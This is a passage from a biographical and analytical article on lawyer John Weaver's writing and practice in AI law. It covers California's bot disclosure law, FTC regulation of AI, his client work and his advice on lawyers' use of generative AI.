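Weaver's support for such a law is consistent with his literal reading of the First Amendment, because he reads it literally only on who has protection. He follows the courts on how much protection they have, and the courts uphold limits on political speech that are narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. He argued that preventing foreign nations and other bad actors from secretly using bots to sway elections is such an interest. He compared the law to the rules that make political committees identify themselves in their advertisements, which the Supreme Court has accepted because they do not stop anyone from speaking.

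EFF was more concerned about the people behind the bots, who might lose their anonymity. Weaver replied that these people could post the same words themselves from an anonymous account. His answer is fair as far as the message goes, but it doesn't account for reach, since nobody can post by hand as often as a network of bots.

Weaver's own principle creates a harder problem for laws that require bots to identify themselves. In Slate, he had summed up equal protection as "Do unto bots as you would do unto you", but no law makes people announce that they are human, so a label required only of bots treats the two kinds of speaker differently. The requirement is easier to defend if the First Amendment exists for listeners, because they still receive every message and also learn where it came from. Weaver would have done better to base his whole theory on listeners.

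He also wanted the bill to be tougher on platforms. An earlier draft gave them 72 hours to investigate a reported bot and decide whether to label or remove it, and Weaver called dropping this requirement a mistake. He argued that legislators could extend the deadline if it was too short, and that platforms could suspend accounts instead of removing them if they might remove real people by accident. In January he had doubted that platforms could police so many accounts. Checking only reported accounts is easier than searching all of them, but platforms would still have to work out which ones are bots.

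The law took effect in July 2019 and exempted platforms, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). EFF called the narrower version "a crucial victory". California legislators took up a new bot disclosure bill in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 410* (2025), explained that generative AI had caused bots to proliferate since the first law.

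### Deception, values and bans

Earlier in 2018, Weaver had written in the column about AI that deceives people. His examples were fake videos of world leaders, phishing messages that imitate a friend, and Cambridge Analytica, the firm that reportedly used millions of Facebook profiles to target voters in 2016. He asked whether Facebook and Cambridge Analytica had broken any state law that Massachusetts could enforce. He then distinguished personal data from "personal information" in American law. Massachusetts's data breach statute defines personal information as a name combined with something like a Social Security or bank account number, so a list of the pages someone likes on Facebook doesn't qualify, even if it reveals a lot about them.

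Consumer protection law offers another route. In 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general warned that using deepfakes, voice cloning or chatbots for fraud could violate existing law, according to Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts AG Warns AI Systems Subject to Consumer Protection, Anti-Bias Laws* (2024). The warning is not binding law, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). It also fits a phishing message much better than it fits the work of Cambridge Analytica, which was trying to win votes rather than sell something.

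Weaver (2019) used the column to propose a federal approach. He feared that rules for particular technologies would go wrong, so he wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to impose three broad sets of values on all AI:

- Beneficence and confirmation: developers must ensure that their AI does no harm or show that its benefits more than offset the harm, and outsiders must be able to test it.
- Justice and fairness: AI must not discriminate, and developers must account for historical bias in their data.
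- Respect and honesty: people must know when AI is in use and be able to decline to take part.

Weaver thought the FTC could do this under its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, though he preferred that Congress authorize it expressly. The FTC would probably need authorization from Congress to require beneficence. Under current law, the agency can call a practice unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Weaver's rule would reverse the burden by requiring the developer to show that the benefits were greater, a large change that he did not discuss.

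Even broad rules depend on what counts as AI. Weaver (2020) discussed how hard this is to define in contracts. He noted that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, list eight definitions, and that the standard for what counts as AI keeps changing. Chess, for example, was a test of machine intelligence until computers became good at it. The difficulty is arguably worse in a contract than in a statute. An agency could update a legal definition, but a company that promises in 2020 not to use "AI" on a client's data may have to argue years later about what the word meant when it signed.

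Weaver (2021) considered whether governments should ban a technology. Amnesty International wanted New York to ban facial recognition, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons. Weaver admired both campaigns but thought neither ban would last, because some parties always refuse to join and those who join fall behind those who don't. He applied this argument even to landmines, the campaigners' favorite example of a successful ban. Eighty percent of the world's nations had joined the treaty against landmines, but he suspected that armies had given them up mainly because better weapons were available.

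The argument fits weapons better than facial recognition. A country that gives up autonomous weapons may face an enemy that has them, but when a police department gives up facial recognition, it loses a way to catch criminals without the criminals gaining the technology. New York can also enforce a ban on its own police without anyone else's agreement. Weaver's belief in acting early supports a ban on autonomous weapons, contrary to his conclusion, because if a technology cannot be withdrawn once it has spread, the best time to ban it is before it spreads.

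He also made a mistake when he accused the campaigners of exaggeration. He disputed Amnesty's claim that facial recognition had sometimes been 95% inaccurate by citing a 2018 federal evaluation in which, he wrote, only 0.2% of algorithms failed to match two photos of the same person. The figure was the share of database searches that failed with the best software, and it does not measure how police systems perform on the street. His footnote contained better evidence for the campaigners, from a 2019 federal study that often found false matches 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

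Weaver took that concern seriously and supported temporary pauses, during which cities and schools could check what each developer had done to reduce bias before adopting the software. He also hoped the campaigners would count accountability and tighter limits as success, even if they never won a complete ban.

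## Advising clients and speaking in public

Weaver's clients mostly want to know what existing law lets them do, whereas his column was about what the law on AI ought to be. McLane Middleton lists three AI matters for him, all for companies whose software handles data about people, and none involving a robot or a claim to legal personhood.

### The AI practice

One client, a maker of customer-modeling software, had Weaver assess the risks of its AI systems. Such software typically predicts customers' behavior from records of their past behavior. An assessor has to work out how the predictions could cause harm and whether the company would notice. *Documents for AI Governance* (Weaver, 2025) lists biased results, security weaknesses and "model drift" among the risks to look for. Model drift occurs when conditions change and the data a model learned from no longer describes the people whose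 behavior it predicts.

A research firm had a subtler problem. The AI it used to analyse aggregated data could potentially identify people in records that carried no names. This kind of identification predates modern AI. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's records in hospital data without names by matching his birth date, sex and postal code to a voter list. AI can do such matching on a much larger scale. Privacy laws usually exempt anonymous data, so a company that becomes able to identify people may take on legal duties it had not planned for.

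The third client manages databases for labor unions and wanted to use AI to assess individuals' employment and retirement benefits. An error could cost someone part of a pension. Federal law requires most private-sector benefit plans to give specific reasons when they deny a claim, which is difficult if the decision came from a program that cannot show how it reached its result. The firm does not say what Weaver advised in any of these matters.

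Clients were already worried about having to explain AI decisions in 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The regulation covers many American companies that do business with people in Europe. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone, and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Weaver told lawless.tech that the vast majority of AI then in use could not meet these requirements. Clients asked him how to show that they were at least trying to comply, in the hope of avoiding penalties. He called AI law "a niche practice", though a growing one.

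Weaver probably overstated the technical obstacle. A company can often stay outside the rule by having a person make the real decision. In a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's highest court held that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. This requirement is hard to meet with a large neural network but manageable with many simpler scoring programs.

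AI is the smallest part of the practice Weaver's firm describes, with three matters listed, compared with eight in real estate and six in cybersecurity and privacy. Weaver is outside real estate counsel to a national chain of RV dealers, and he represented a regional retailer when it bought a $50 million distribution center. He also led a team that secured health information and negotiated with customers after several ransomware attacks on an international communications company. After an attack, he coordinates the insurers, forensic investigators and IT staff, and works out what the law requires the client to do.

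Weaver's AI work is much more like his privacy work than his property work. In both AI and privacy, he assesses a system's risks before anything goes wrong, then advises on policies to control them. According to Ogilvie, Weaver jokes that he is the only thing at the center of the Venn diagram of real estate and AI.

The dates of his promotions are uncertain. He was still an associate when lawless.tech interviewed him in 2018. In an undated announcement, McLane Middleton said it had elected him a director and named him chair of its Real Estate Practice Group. The announcement lists him in the Cybersecurity and Privacy Group, which the firm still called the Privacy and Data Security Practice Group in October 2020. He was not among the new directors that McLane Middleton (2023) announced on 3 January 2023, but he was a director by that September, so he was probably elected between late 2020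 and the end of 2022.

That announcement does not mention an AI group. McLane Middleton had one by June 2023, and by about September it was calling Weaver the group's chair in *John Weaver to Present at the 2023 Federal Practice Institute*, which advertised his talk at the federal courthouse in New Hampshire. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may explain the timing. Weaver's byline on a December 2025 article lists him as chair of both the AI and real estate groups, but by April 2026 the firm described him as a member of the real estate group.

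### Advice on generative AI

Weaver began advising other lawyers as well because of ChatGPT. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers, Bar Associations, and Courts*, Weaver (2023) warned that lawyers who put client information into a public chatbot without the client's informed consent risk breaching their duty of confidentiality. The companies behind the chatbot may have access to whatever a user enters. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee took a similar position on tools that learn from what users type.

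In Ogilvie's profile, Weaver gave an example of how lawyers can use chatbots safely, which is to ask whether a lease provision favors the landlord or the tenant. The lawyer can leave out anything about the client, and Weaver thought the software did "a pretty decent job". A property lawyer can also quickly check the answer, though Weaver did not mention this. Legal research is riskier, and Weaver pointed to the New York lawyer who relied on ChatGPT for a brief and cited decisions that neither the court nor the other side could find.

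For the same reason, he opposed blanket rules. He wrote that a single rule for all AI would be like responding to the arrival of roller skates with a single rule for "transportation". He wanted bar associations to publish guidance instead, partly because he expected AI to soon be inside software lawyers already used. He was right, and a ban would have been very hard to follow.

Weaver warns businesses about what AI can infer. Someone who repeatedly searches for skin cancer may not realise that a search engine could infer that they, or someone close to them, have the disease. Weaver considers that inference sensitive health information, even though the person never disclosed a diagnosis. Washington State legislators took a similar view in their 2023 health privacy law, which expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data. A business that lists only the data it collects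 would miss these inferences, because its software produces them afterwards.

Weaver also hoped that AI would help people who cannot afford a lawyer, especially in landlord-tenant and domestic violence cases, where one side often has much more power. A startup called DoNotPay had offered to feed a litigant advice through an earpiece in court, which led to accusations of practising law without a licence. Weaver took the offer as a sign of demand. Courts already publish standard forms for people without lawyers, and he asked whether they could also publish a list of apps they had vetted.

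Vetting products would be the hard part. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A court could require such tests before approving a product, but it would need money and expertise to judge the results, and would have to repeat the review whenever the software changed. Still, tenants are going to ask chatbots for help, and a short approved list would be better than leaving them to guess.

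For businesses, Weaver set out seven kinds of governance document in Business NH Magazine on 17 December 2025:

- an acceptable use policy for employees
- ethical guidelines, with ways to put them into practice
- a public statement of how the company uses AI
- a privacy policy that covers the data its AI collects
- a framework for finding and reducing risks
- a plan for responding when something goes wrong
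- training materials

A company just starting with AI may need only the acceptable use policy and an updated privacy policy. Weaver warned that the public statement must match what the company does, because a false one could be an unfair or deceptive practice. In 2019 he had wanted the FTC to require honesty and fairness of every AI developer. Here he advised companies to write similar commitments themselves, under existing consumer protection laws.

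He also claimed that governance documents lower insurance premiums and help companies deploy AI faster, but he offered no evidence for either. The documents do little unless someone enforces them. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, only 9% said their firm had a written AI policy that it enforced, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). An ignored policy could even hurt a company in court, since it shows managers knew about the risk.

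### The law-firm forecast

In 2023 Weaver imagined a private AI application on a law firm's own server. It would draw on the firm's documents and its legal research account, send nothing to outsiders, and write better first drafts than a public chatbot. By February 2024 he was calling this the "holy grail", using commercial leases as his example, and he predicted that such systems would be more widely available and used within two to five years. A few firms, including Dentons and Gunderson Dettmer, had already announced closed systems.

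He expected the systems to be small language models, which Ogilvie describes as closed systems on a firm's servers. But a model's size doesn't determine where it runs, since a firm can run a large model privately and a public chatbot can use a small one. Lawyers mainly need to keep client data confidential, and a contract with an outside provider may be enough.

If the forecast was about AI tools built for legal work, it came true quickly at large firms. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used such tools in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). The firms reported on themselves and chose which questions to answer, so the figure may overstate adoption. Some build custom tools, while others rely more on software companies. Rupp Pfalzgraf, a midsize firm, also started building its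 own tools after using generative AI for research, according to Legaltech News' *How One Midsize Law Firm Found Its Footing Building Proprietary Gen AI* (2025).

Weaver's private server appears to be less common. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* reports that many firms that build their own tools put them on top of large models from big technology companies. In September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Usa* relayed a Financial Times report that Latham & Watkins had bought its own servers and was adapting downloadable Nvidia models on them, to keep its most sensitive client data away from cloud providers. No other international firm had publicly done this. Latham had revenue of $8.3 billion in its latest year, so its example is weak evidence of what a regional firm can afford.

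The most likely reason is that law firms came to accept outside providers. Weaver had written in 2023 that it was "far from certain" that Microsoft and Google would come up with a product lawyers could safely use. Most large firms seem to have decided that a provider now offers one. His forecast still has more than two years to run, and downloadable models have made private systems cheaper since he made it.

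Weaver's older warning about public chatbots matters more for small practices. In a 2026 survey by the software company Clio, reported by the North Carolina Bar Association, 71% of solo lawyers and 75% of small firms used AI. Many of their most common tools were consumer products, and more than half of these practices had no AI policy.

### Talks, bar posts and awards

On 9 January 2014, six weeks after the book came out, Weaver appeared on a HuffPost Live panel about humans and robots with the roboticists Maja Matarić and Pieter Abbeel and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a prominent critic of treating robots as persons. Over the next two years he spoke at six public libraries in Massachusetts and New Hampshire. He also spoke to professional audiences, giving talks such as "Zoning for Droning" in 2015 and "Welcome to Your Obsolescence" for the American Bar Association's labor lawyers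 in 2016.

His most distant engagement was the World AI Conference in Shanghai. McLane Middleton's *John Weaver to Speak at World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai* gives the date as 30 August without a year, but it must have been 2019, since the conference met in September in 2018 and in July in 2020. Weaver planned to argue that governments could use AI to remove bias from their decisions and so strengthen the rule of law. He wanted technical requirements for government AI and policies that made it more accessible to the public. His argument depends on these conditions, because software trained on biased decisions can repeat the bias, and citizens cannot tell whether it has done so if the government keeps the system secret.

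On 28 October 2020, Weaver again discussed legal personhood for AI, on a panel at the American Bar Association's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics National Institute. The panel was called "How Do You Solve a Problem Like Sophia?", after the robot whose Saudi citizenship he had criticised. It covered existing examples of legal personhood and a possible route to personhood for strong AI. Weaver had earlier proposed personhood for much simpler machines, such as delivery drones. He later joined the institute's steering committee and was its vice-chair by September 2025, according to McLane Middleton's *John Weaver to Present on AI Webinar for TerraLex*.

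Since 2023 he has mostly trained other professionals. That November he gave a free online lecture for Massachusetts Continuing Legal Education (MCLE), in a series whose earlier speakers included the Supreme Court reporters Nina Totenberg and Adam Liptak. According to MCLE's *AI in the Law*, the last item on his agenda was whether AI is an existential crisis for lawyers. He also chaired an MCLE programme in which three sitting Massachusetts judges discussed how litigants and courts use AI. The TerraLex webinar drew on both his fields, applying the duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to real estate deals. In June 2026 he helped teach a New Hampshire Bar Association course on real estate law that included the responsible use of AI.

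The Boston Bar Association made him co-chair of its Privacy, Cybersecurity & Digital Law section for a two-year term starting on 1 September 2023. His firm's biography still lists the post as "2023-present", so either he stayed on or the entry is out of date. On 14 April 2026, Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly gave him an Innovation Champion Award, which honors people who change legal work through technology. He was one of six winners in that category, according to the publication's *Legal Excellence in Innovation Awards & Virtual Summit*.

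Most of his other professional honors are for property law. Boston Magazine listed him among its top real estate lawyers from 2021 to 2025, and Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly named him a "Go to Commercial Real Estate Attorney" in December 2025. Super Lawyers, which published Ogilvie's profile of him as an AI lawyer, lists him as a top-rated real estate attorney.
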